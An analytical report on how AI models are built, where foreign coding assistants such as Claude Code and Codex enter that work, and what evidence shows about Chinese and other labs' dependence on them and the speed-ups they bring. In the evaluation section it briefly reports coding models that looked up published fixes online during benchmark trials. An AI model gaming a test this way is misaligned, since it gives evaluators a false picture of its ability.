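# Foreign coding assistants and a nation's ability to build its own AI models

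## How a frontier model is built, and where coding assistants enter the work

A coding assistant is a product that takes a programming task described in plain language, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails. The two best known are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, both American companies. Some of their users build AI models outside the United States, and the companies and the US government can end those users' access. How badly losing access would hurt a country's model-building depends on how much of that work is programming.

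A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts over weeks of computation. Few companies describe the whole process of building a model. The American company Reflection did so in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Beam, its first model, is the main example here. Beam is not a frontier model, but Reflection built it in the same stages.

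### From web pages to a working model

Building a model starts with acquiring and cleaning text, as in the standard pipeline that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Reflection began with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. Software then sorted the documents by subject, removed near-copies and applied a series of filters. These steps reduced 111 trillion tokens of English and technical text (a token is a word or a piece of one) to 9.7 trillion. To choose the filters, a program listed simple rules and measured how much each would raise the average quality of the remaining text. Engineers looked at what the leading rules would delete, picked one and repeated the process. PDF files needed their own pipeline, which had unusual problems, such as an image measuring 8 by 1,650 pixels that made every batch containing it fail.

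An assistant can write nearly all of this code, but judging documents is harder to delegate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek brought in more subject experts to define what good data looks like for its latest model.

Engineers also have to write the software that spreads training over thousands of chips. Its lowest layer consists of kernels, short programs that tell a chip exactly how to carry out one operation. A slow kernel wastes chip time at every step of training, so builders put a lot of effort into making kernels fast. In at least one case, reported in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), assistants wrote all the kernel code. Claude models working through Claude Code and another assistant, Cursor, produced two advanced kernels, one for each of two generations of Nvidia chips. The researchers' steering was substantial enough to be the subject of the paper,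 so the case is stronger evidence that assistants can write and debug kernels than that they know what to try.

Before the big run come many small ones. Reflection tested every proposed change to its recipe on a "ladder" of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters that a model uses for any one token. (Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time.) The engineers scored each change by its compute efficiency:

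$$CE = \frac{C_{\text{base}}(L)}{C}$$

Here *C* is the computation that the changed recipe used, *L* is the prediction error it reached, and *C*<sub>base</sub>(*L*) is the computation that the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error. Reflection treated scores within 5% of 1 as noise. One change that passed easily was its classifier for judging web pages, which scored 1.35 against a widely used open-source one, meaning that training with the older classifier would have needed 35% more computation to reach the same error. An assistant can write the change, launch the test and tabulate the outcome, but how long the test runs depends on the chips.

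Pretraining is the long run in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection of text. Beam's pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips and covered 23.8 trillion tokens, much of it repeated material. During the run, people watch for crashes and for numbers drifting out of range. An assistant can help find the cause of a crash and make the software faster. Speed matters because the chips did only about 21% of the arithmetic they theoretically could. No builder gets close to 100%, but better engineering could raise that figure and reduce the need for extra chips.

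A freshly pretrained model continues text but cannot yet do jobs, so engineers post-train it. They first fine-tune the model on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training program makes the successful behavior more likely. Reinforcement learning has become a very large computation. Reflection ran it for four weeks on 10,500 chips, more than it used for pretraining, and collected over 100 million attempts.

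The attempts need tasks, each with a problem, an environment to work in and a way to check the answer. Making these tasks used to take a great deal of manual effort, but DeepSeek now gives most of that work to AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps). For a coding task, one agent checks whether a public software project will build and run in an isolated container, then designs an extension to the project, along with tests for it. A second agent prepares the environment and deletes traces of the solution. Several more attempt the task, another reviews what happened, and a repair agent fixes the faults. DeepSeek used no new training algorithm for this model and credits essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments.

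This is probably the stage where coding assistants can take over the most work, since the product is software and other software can test it. They still fail often. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the automated builder succeeded 40% of the time, which was enough to yield 50,000 verified environments. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns of a worse failure, in which environments look fine but never run the intended tests. Plenty of the work is also still manual. The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and found researchers spending significant time building environments themselves because they thought poorly of the ones they could buy (*Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Interconnects).

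Some researchers have gone further and had an agent run the whole post-training loop. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the agent searches a public library for training data, fine-tunes a model on what it selects, checks the scores, revises its selection principles and repeats the process. It works within a fixed budget and uses a training pipeline that people built for it.

Engineers also evaluate the model throughout this work. They assemble test questions, keep them out of the training data and write the scoring software. Mistakes in evaluation are easy to make and hard to notice. When Liu and Han (2026) first gave coding models web access in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the internet in 71% of their trials, and the researchers had to discard those runs. An assistant can write a scoring program in minutes, but somebody still has to read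 enough transcripts to notice when a model has looked up the answer.

Serving, the last stage, means running the finished model for its users. Reflection stored Beam's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and added a small "drafter" model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model only has to check them. Assistants can write this kind of software too, but every user's request still takes chip time.

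### Engineers' time and chip time

Work on data pipelines, kernels, practice tasks, scoring and serving software is limited mostly by engineers' time. Test runs of increasing size, pretraining and reinforcement learning are limited mostly by compute, meaning the chips and running time available for training, testing and serving models. A coding assistant speeds up the first group directly. It speeds up the second only by helping engineers get more out of each chip-hour, for example through a faster kernel or a better filter. It can also lengthen the queue for compute, because engineers who produce twice as many ideas need twice as many test runs.

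A South Korean project gives a rough sense of how much of a model's development time goes to pretraining. A consortium led by SK Telecom built A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, in about four months. Pretraining took about 73 days of that, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Even if a coding assistant had eliminated all the other work, the project would still have taken 73 days, making it less than twice as fast. More chips could shorten pretraining, but the labs Lambert visited said they lacked chips, and all wanted more from Nvidia. Lambert also describes building good models as meticulous work across the whole system, from data to training code, with small gains available everywhere. Builders are therefore limited by both chips and this detailed work, and the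 balance differs from one builder to the next.

### Harness and model

Every coding assistant consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it files, tools and instructions. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* classes both Codex and Claude Code as coding harnesses, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also describes Claude Code as the layer around the model. In strict usage, then, Claude Code is the harness around the model Claude.

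The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model the programmer's request with some relevant files. The model replies with an action, such as running the tests. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. One request from the programmer can take hundreds of these rounds, and the harness also has to keep the text within the length the model can handle. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the Codex harness sends its requests to the model over the internet.

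A harness is easy to get and to connect to another model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness is not tied to one company's model. According to rickhigh's *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all put harness code on GitHub under open licenses. If most of an assistant's ability came from its harness, a builder who lost access to an American assistant could replace it quickly.

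A coding assistant's performance depends more on its model than on its harness, the software that runs the model. Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from open-source projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model from China's Alibaba, solved between 10 and 15 across the same three harnesses. At the median, swapping the harness changed the outcome on 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness a second time. Liu and Han also cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

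*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern with smaller effects. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. The harness mostly affected cost. The test covered only three models, all open-weight, and the choice of model would probably explain more of the variation in a more diverse set.

Other evidence, however, shows that the choice of harness can affect a model's score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and other studies have found spreads of more than 20 points. Some of this variation comes from how the harness is connected to the benchmark. In one of those studies, a single harness went from 19.1% to 73.4% with a fuller adapter. But some of it reflects real differences between harnesses. Liu and Han found that OpenCode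 trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with a DeepSeek model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, scored 29 points lower in Codex's harness than in mini-SWE-agent, and that none of the alternative harnesses raised any model's success rate. A poorly matched harness can therefore lower a model's score substantially, but nobody has found one that makes a weak model perform like a strong one.

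A builder who loses access to an American assistant therefore loses mainly the model, and the size of the loss depends on the replacement. It can be smaller than the gap between Opus and a small Qwen. On BOBA's 58 chains of programming requests, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol completed 32, and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, completed 30. All three models ran in mini-SWE-agent.

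### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Moonshot also lets people download Kimi K3, unlike the models that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for Claude Code and Codex, which are hosted. Hosted models stay on machines that the provider controls, and the user sends text over the internet and pays for the amount processed. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists the advantages as a fast start and almost no hardware. In exchange, the user's data leave the premises, and the user relies on the provider for security and availability.

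An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once a builder has a copy, no provider can switch it off, and the builder can modify it. Lu and colleagues point out that "open-source" models are mostly open only in this sense, since their makers do not fully disclose the data and the training process. Running a downloaded model also costs money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than one chip holds. Many people therefore use open-weight models through someone else's servers, as Liu and Han did with DeepSeek's. This is also hosted access, but the user can move the model elsewhere.

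### Who has the chips, and who builds

The United States and China are usually said to hold about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. CNAS and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) both give this figure. CNAS took it from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation.) In October 2026, Epoch's researchers used customs records to work out where chips had ended up since 2022. Their estimate, which appears in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, was lower, at about 82% for the two countries together. The United States had 72% and China had about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The two methods differ enough that the drop may not reflect any real change.

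Either way, the American share is five to seven times China's. If the total is divided by owner instead of location, Chinese companies had just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This excludes smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch's median estimate.

Everyone else shares what remains, and most do not try to match the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski think states that start with little can run models domestically but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Many governments still want a sovereign model, which is built and controlled within the country, usually with state support. CNAS describes the usual method as fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model on local data. But of about 63 government-backed model projects, 25 disclose which existing model they started from, most often American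 company Meta's Llama, while about 40% of model projects train from scratch, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). All of these models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

A country that adapts an existing model skips the original pretraining run, which is one of the largest uses of chip time. It still has to collect text in its own languages and fine-tune, test and serve the model. Much of that is software work, which a coding assistant can speed up even where chips are scarce.

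## What dependence on a foreign coding assistant means, and the evidence for it

A lab's dependence on an American coding assistant is the loss it would suffer if access ended and it had to use its best substitute. Its engineers might use the assistant every day, and prefer it to the alternatives, but the lab depends on it little if the best substitute is almost as good. In principle, someone could measure dependence by comparing how much the lab would get done over some period with the assistant and with the substitute.

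How much a lab loses by switching assistants depends on the period measured. If a lab needs three weeks to move its engineers to a new assistant, and they then work as fast as before, it loses much of a month's work but only a small share of a year's. If another lab switches in an afternoon to a slightly worse assistant, its loss keeps growing for as long as the new assistant remains worse.

The size of the loss depends on how much of their work engineers do with the tool, how good the substitute is and how long they need to switch. Switching takes longer than installing new software, because engineers have to test the replacement on their own code, rewrite any scripts that call the old tool and learn where the new one fails. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes a similar point about suppliers of chips and other inputs,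 whose power depends on switching costs, inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity, as well as on market share. A lab that loses access to a hosted model keeps the code the model has already written, but it cannot stockpile access in advance as it can stockpile chips before an export ban.

The best substitute also depends on who cuts off access. If only Anthropic withdrew Claude Code, a lab could perhaps switch to Codex. If the US government cut off access to every American model, the lab would have to use a Chinese one or write more of the code by hand. A lab therefore depends on American assistants as a group at least as much as it depends on any one of them.

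### Four test cases

If every engineer at a lab uses Claude Code, but a domestic assistant does the same work equally well, the lab's dependence amounts to a few weeks of disruption if it loses access. This may be true of a lot of ordinary office and programming work. In KrASIA's *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits?*, Huang Dongxu, technology chief of the database company PingCAP, explained that he had been using Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 as agents, but began moving to DeepSeek V4 after concluding that most everyday work does not need especially strong coding ability. PingCAP does not build models, so its needs may be easier to meet than a model-builder's.

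Measuring a lab's dependence on a foreign coding assistant requires knowing how much other work waits on the tasks it is used for. Counting users, or even hours of use, would miss this. Suppose only two of a lab's 200 engineers use the tool, but they use it to write the kernels for pretraining. A staff survey would put use at 1%. If the two engineers' kernels were worse without the tool, and a 60-day training run took 10% longer as a result, the lab would lose six days on every chip in the cluster.

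Nobody can switch off a foreign open-weight model that a lab runs on its own servers, so the lab would lose almost nothing at first if relations with the model's maker ended. The loss would grow as newer models came out that the lab could not get. Woodward and Rogoyski raise this possibility for countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure. The Chinese government could restrict future releases, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

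The remaining case is a foreign harness with a domestic model. Zhang Chi, now at Peking University, worked on AI models at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, from 2025 until early 2026. In an April 2026 interview, Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, he said a colleague had modified the Claude Code harness into TongTong, a tool that can call Qwen or DeepSeek instead of Claude. Zhang did not expect it to be very useful with those models. Claude Code's source code had leaked by then, and he called the leak "far from enough" because the model matters most. A lab that uses only the harness therefore depends very little on Anthropic, since it could keep its copy or write another. A lab that calls Claude from its own harness is nearly as dependent as one that uses Claude Code with Claude.

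### Cutting off and watching

A supplier can collect information as well as end access. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that a state gains two powers when it controls a hub of a global network, a point that most of the traffic passes through. It can cut others off from the hub, which they called the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from the traffic, which they called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone.

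A state needs the right laws and institutions at home to watch a network's users or cut them off. Farrell and Newman compared financial messaging, where the United States and its allies could do both to banks, with the internet, where the United States could watch but had no institutions for demanding that other countries lose access. They distinguished these powers from ordinary dependence between two countries, in which one relies on the other for a good and has no substitute supplier.

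Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud servers that run them. A US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and they regard that order as the closing of a chokepoint. The comparison with financial messaging is imperfect because a bank has to use the messaging system that other banks use, whereas an engineer can switch coding assistants without anyone else switching. Farrell and Newman thought their theory was unlikely to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. Cutting a lab off from a coding assistant therefore hurts it only to the extent that the substitutes are worse, which matches the earlier definition of dependence.

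A foreign company that hosts a coding model can see parts of a lab's work when the lab's engineers use the model, even if an equally good domestic assistant is available. The harness sends the model whatever files the task requires, which can include training code, data filters and notes on failed experiments. A lab that runs an open-weight model on its own servers exposes none of this. Connecting a foreign harness to a domestic model carries some risk, though less than using a foreign-hosted model, because software that the lab has not inspected might send information back to its maker.

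In mid-2026, developers found that Claude Code inspected users' time zones and network settings and put subtle markers into the prompts it sent to Anthropic, according to a Reuters story published in The Standard as *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*. An Anthropic employee called the feature an experiment, begun in March, to catch unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The findings show that a supplier can add monitoring to a coding assistant without telling its users. They concern who the users were, and are not evidence that Anthropic studied anyone's training code or that the US government saw any of it.

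### What visitors to Chinese labs heard

The best-known evidence that model-builders use these assistants comes from a group of foreign engineers and writers who toured Chinese labs around the end of April 2026. One of them, Lambert, wrote in Interconnects that he visited Moonshot, Z.ai, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and Tsinghua University within 36 hours, and also went to Alibaba's Beijing campus. Some researchers told him they built with their own companies' tools, such as the command-line assistants for Kimi and GLM. But everyone who discussed their tools mentioned Claude, even though Anthropic does not allow its use in China. Surprisingly few mentioned Codex.

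Matt White, technology chief of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports widely used software for training models, was on the same trip. In *Eight Days in China*, he writes that people repeatedly brought up Claude Code without his asking, both at the labs and over meals, but hardly mentioned Codex or Cursor. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, also written by a member of the group, gives the most specific account. Its author met technicians who used Claude Code to build their models, including one who wrote his prompts in English.

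The three writers went on the same trip and met many of the same people, so their accounts amount to one sample. Because the accounts agree, it is unlikely that any of the writers misheard. They also show that some people who build models at leading Chinese labs use Claude Code for that work.

It is harder to say how many researchers at these labs use Claude, and the visitors' accounts could overstate the number. If ten researchers picked at random all used Claude, it would be safe to conclude that most of their colleagues did too, because ten in a row would happen only about once in a thousand tries if half did. But the labs hosted the visits, and China Chatbot describes usually meeting just a few people at each company and warns that they were trying to make a good impression. White found that most labs mix researchers who studied in the West and speak fluent English with others who trained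 in China and mainly speak Chinese. The English speakers were probably more likely to meet the visitors, and they may also be more likely to use American tools.

The researchers were probably telling the truth when they told influential foreigners that they used a competitor's product, because they had little to gain by saying so. Moonshot and Z.ai have their own coding tools to promote, and an anonymous source told *The Beijing News* that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad, according to China Chatbot. The researchers might have exaggerated their enthusiasm out of politeness, but that would not explain why they were so much less enthusiastic about Codex.

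An earlier sample suggests that the pattern was not limited to the tour. In January 2026 the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen developers working on AI in Shanghai and the Hangzhou area. None were using a Chinese coding tool; they used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. Jeffrey Ding quotes Wang's account in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026). Wang allowed for some confirmation bias. The sample may also have included few model-builders, since "working on AI" can mean building applications on top of someone else's model.

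These samples are good evidence of use and preference but weak evidence of dependence. They don't show how much of the work the assistants did or how much slower the researchers would be without Claude. A researcher who uses Claude twice a week for plotting scripts and one who has it write most of the training code would both say that they build with Claude.

### What an insider and company records add

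Zhang Chi's testimony bears more directly on dependence because he compared foreign and Chinese tools. He found Claude Code and Codex so useful that part of him no longer wanted to take on PhD students, since he could give the assistants the same instructions and save money. He found Chinese models impractical for the jobs that interested him. If this were true across a whole lab, the lab would depend heavily on foreign assistants because it would lack a practical domestic substitute.

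Zhang's answers about other people are less clear. When the interviewer asked whether everybody in Chinese AI now used Claude Code, Zhang said no and gave himself as an example, since he was more comfortable with Copilot, another American assistant. He then agreed when the interviewer suggested that basically everybody was using agentic AI from the United States, but this is weak evidence because he gave a one-word answer to a leading question. Zhang also thought that future ByteDance models would be partly built with Claude, because the company's international divisions can use Cursor, which can run on Claude. However, he had worked on a mathematics team at ByteDance and did not describe how the pretraining team wrote its code.

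Zhang also said that one of his students uses OpenClaw, an agent program then very popular in China, to supervise training runs. When a run stalls or a chip fails, the agent stops the process, looks for the bug and restarts the run. The group was thinking of having it check every 30 or 60 minutes so that everyone could sleep. This resembles the second test case, since one agent can keep a large computation from standing idle. But Zhang did not say which model the agent called. If it was Chinese, the story is an example of what a domestic substitute can do.

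Company spending is firmer evidence than conversation, because it shows that managers have decided the tool is worth paying for. Ant, the Chinese payments group, gave employees corporate Claude accounts, and ByteDance let engineers claim personal subscriptions as expenses, according to the *Financial Times* reporting summarized in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Five employees described the ByteDance scheme. Both companies build their own models, but they also employ many programmers who don't work on them, and the summary does not specify which teams used Claude.

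Official figures can understate dependence on foreign coding assistants. The research firm IDC reports that Alibaba's coding tool Qoder has 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding. Ding could not find IDC's method, but guesses that the figure comes from surveys of companies and so reflects the tools that firms have officially adopted. Their engineers may still use Claude Code. In a popular post that Ding translated from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, a user claims that programmers at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu rarely used their own companies' coding tools. The poster seems to know the industry but offers no figures.

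Alibaba then banned Claude Code at work from 10 July, according to The Next Web (2026), and recommended Qoder instead. The ban took effect about a week after it was first reported, so a large company can at least order a switch quickly. If Alibaba published how fast its model teams worked before and after the ban, comparing the two would come close to measuring dependence directly. Alibaba released its flagship model Qwen3.8 Max in August (*RealCLI*, 2026), but this is weak evidence about dependence because engineers had probably done most of the work on the model before July.

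Some engineers also seem not to have wanted to switch. A reader who commented on Ding's article had asked acquaintances at Alibaba about the ban. They had previously been able to run Claude in an internal cloud workspace, which the reader took to be a way of keeping company code from leaking, but they found Claude Code on their own computers much more convenient. They also thought its model was better than what they got in Qoder. This account is secondhand and anonymous. When China's National Vulnerability Database warned about Claude Code on 8 July, it advised users either to uninstall the affected versions or to upgrade to a clean one. Ding takes the second option as recognition that developers might not be willing to give up the tool.

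### How good the domestic substitute is

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how well a substitute for a foreign coding assistant performs on a lab's own work. DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult tasks from the daily work of more than 50 of its engineers, including new features, bug fixes and code for Nvidia chips, and kept 30 after checking their quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 67% of the 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47%, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, one task more than DeepSeek's model. Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning passed 73%, and the best model in the comparison passed 80%, four tasks more than DeepSeek's.

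These tasks are closer to model-building than any public benchmark, and DeepSeek would have lost little on them by using its own model instead of Opus 4.5. The company also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for agentic coding in their daily work. Asked whether it was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes, 39% leaned toward yes and fewer than 9% said no. Respondents complained about trivial mistakes, misread instructions and overthinking on some tasks.

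DeepSeek was evaluating its own product, and its staff may have been reluctant to criticize it. The survey also left out anyone who had not tried the model. Still, when DeepSeek released V4 in April, it called the model its internal "go-to agentic coding model" but acknowledged that it lagged behind Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, according to OODA Loop's *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the lab was somewhat behind the best American tools but could work without them.

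That is hard to reconcile with Zhang Chi's opinion that Chinese models were not practical for his work. Part of the explanation is that he spoke shortly before V4 came out. Another part may be the difference between benchmarks and daily work. V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as Opus 4.6's 80.8%, yet DeepSeek itself wrote that open models still lagged behind closed ones as coding agents. Zhang thought that Chinese companies in general tuned their models to benchmarks and that the scores did not carry over to real use. A lab that judged a domestic substitute by public scores could easily underestimate its dependence on the foreign assistant.

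The substitutes have also changed since the spring. *RealCLI* lists Kimi K3 as a July release and GLM 5.3 as an August one, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. In the BOBA results in the previous section, Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's model on chained programming requests but fell well short of Claude. On that kind of work, a lab would lose little by switching to Kimi from Codex but more by switching from Claude. Chinese researchers seem to prefer Claude, so the gap between Kimi and Claude is the relevant one for them.

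### Model-builders outside China

All of this evidence concerns China, and none of it covers model-builders in South Korea, India, France, Canada or the Gulf states. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, so organizations there were certainly using them. This does not show that the teams building sovereign models were among the users, or that they had much trouble replacing Anthropic's models.

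Dependence in these countries could be higher or lower than in China. Their labs can download the same Chinese open-weight models, which limits the loss if they have chips or can rent servers to run them. But a lab in Seoul or Paris can normally buy Claude Code openly, so it has had less reason than a Chinese lab to keep a substitute ready. It may also have built the assistant more deeply into its daily work, and would then need longer to switch.

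## How much coding assistants speed up model-building

If a lab loses Claude Code, it slows down by the difference between its speed with Claude Code and its speed with the next-best assistant. Published estimates of how much assistants speed people up range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain, mostly because researchers measured different things.

Some studies have measured coding speed, meaning how quickly a programmer finishes a task or how much code they write. Others have measured how much software gets finished, tested and put to use. Very few have measured how fast a lab's models improve, which matters most to a country that wants to build its own. A big gain in coding speed can produce only a modest gain in finished software and an even smaller one in how fast the models improve.

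### Faster coding

The best-known experiment found that AI made programmers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI. Those tasks took 19% longer with AI, which mostly meant the Cursor editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Today's assistants are several generations newer, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The programmers' mistake is still relevant because many later figures come from asking people how much faster they work.

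METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered both figures unreliable because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger than measured, though these data cannot show by how much.

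Surveys give higher estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and they reported that AI made them faster by a median of three times. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR thinks the answers differ because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for a dataset. Seven respondents reported gains in value of ten times or more. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than the rest.

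*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to study 802 developers at a business-software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main program. By April 2026 the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Part of that rise happened across the whole company, whether or not people used AI. The main estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times. The changes also got bigger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

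The gain was very uneven. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, although productive people may just use AI more. Developers gained about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could have been chance. AI labs may therefore gain more than most businesses, because their training code is probably newer than most business software.

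AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which reviewers at the time considered big advances. This is weak evidence that a company loses little by using a slightly older model, because only 36 developers in the study were still working without AI after the later release, and He and colleagues could not see which model anyone was using.

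### From code to finished software

The extra code creates more work for reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automatic review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before. That is only mildly reassuring for a model-builder, because a fault in training data or scoring software can go unnoticed for months.

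*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, includes less encouraging figures from Faros AI, a company that analyzes engineering data. In May 2026, individual output across 22,000 developers was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain survives to the end of the process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one who took up AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. For developers who used everything from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the gain shrank at each step:

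| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases rose by 30%. They also found more new apps in the app stores but no rise in the total use of new apps.

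They explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one makes up for a lack of the other. It ranges from zero, where the scarcer input sets the limit, to high values, where either input can replace the other. They estimated it at 0.25, which is low, so a team that gets ten times as much code benefits only a little if its reviewers have no more hours than before.

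Unlike these developers, a lab uses most of its software only internally. This should help it, because a data filter, for example, is finished as soon as it runs correctly. But the lab then has to wait for a training run to learn whether the filter was any good. Demirer and colleagues' data do not cover internal software like this.

How much work is left for people also depends on what a model can do unsupervised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six recent models that Epoch AI tested on its own everyday tasks. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying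 the main findings.

They are improving quickly. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had reported a best average of 65%, reached by both Fable 5.2's predecessor and an earlier Astra. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes a similar rise on a set of freelance jobs that a model has to complete from start to finish, with the best success rate going from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Work that falls short can still save hours, but only if someone is available to repair it and the repair takes less time than starting from nothing.

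### Why a project speeds up less than its coding

Suppose that a model-building project without an assistant spends 30% of its time on coding, 50% waiting for compute and 20% on judgement, such as deciding what to try next. These shares are illustrative, as are the others in this section. If an assistant makes the coding three times faster and changes nothing else, coding shrinks from 30% of the original time to 10%. The project then takes 10 + 50 + 20 = 80% of the original time, so it goes 1.25 times as fast. In general, if coding takes a share *c* of the time and goes *s* times faster, the speed-up of the whole project is

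$$S = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

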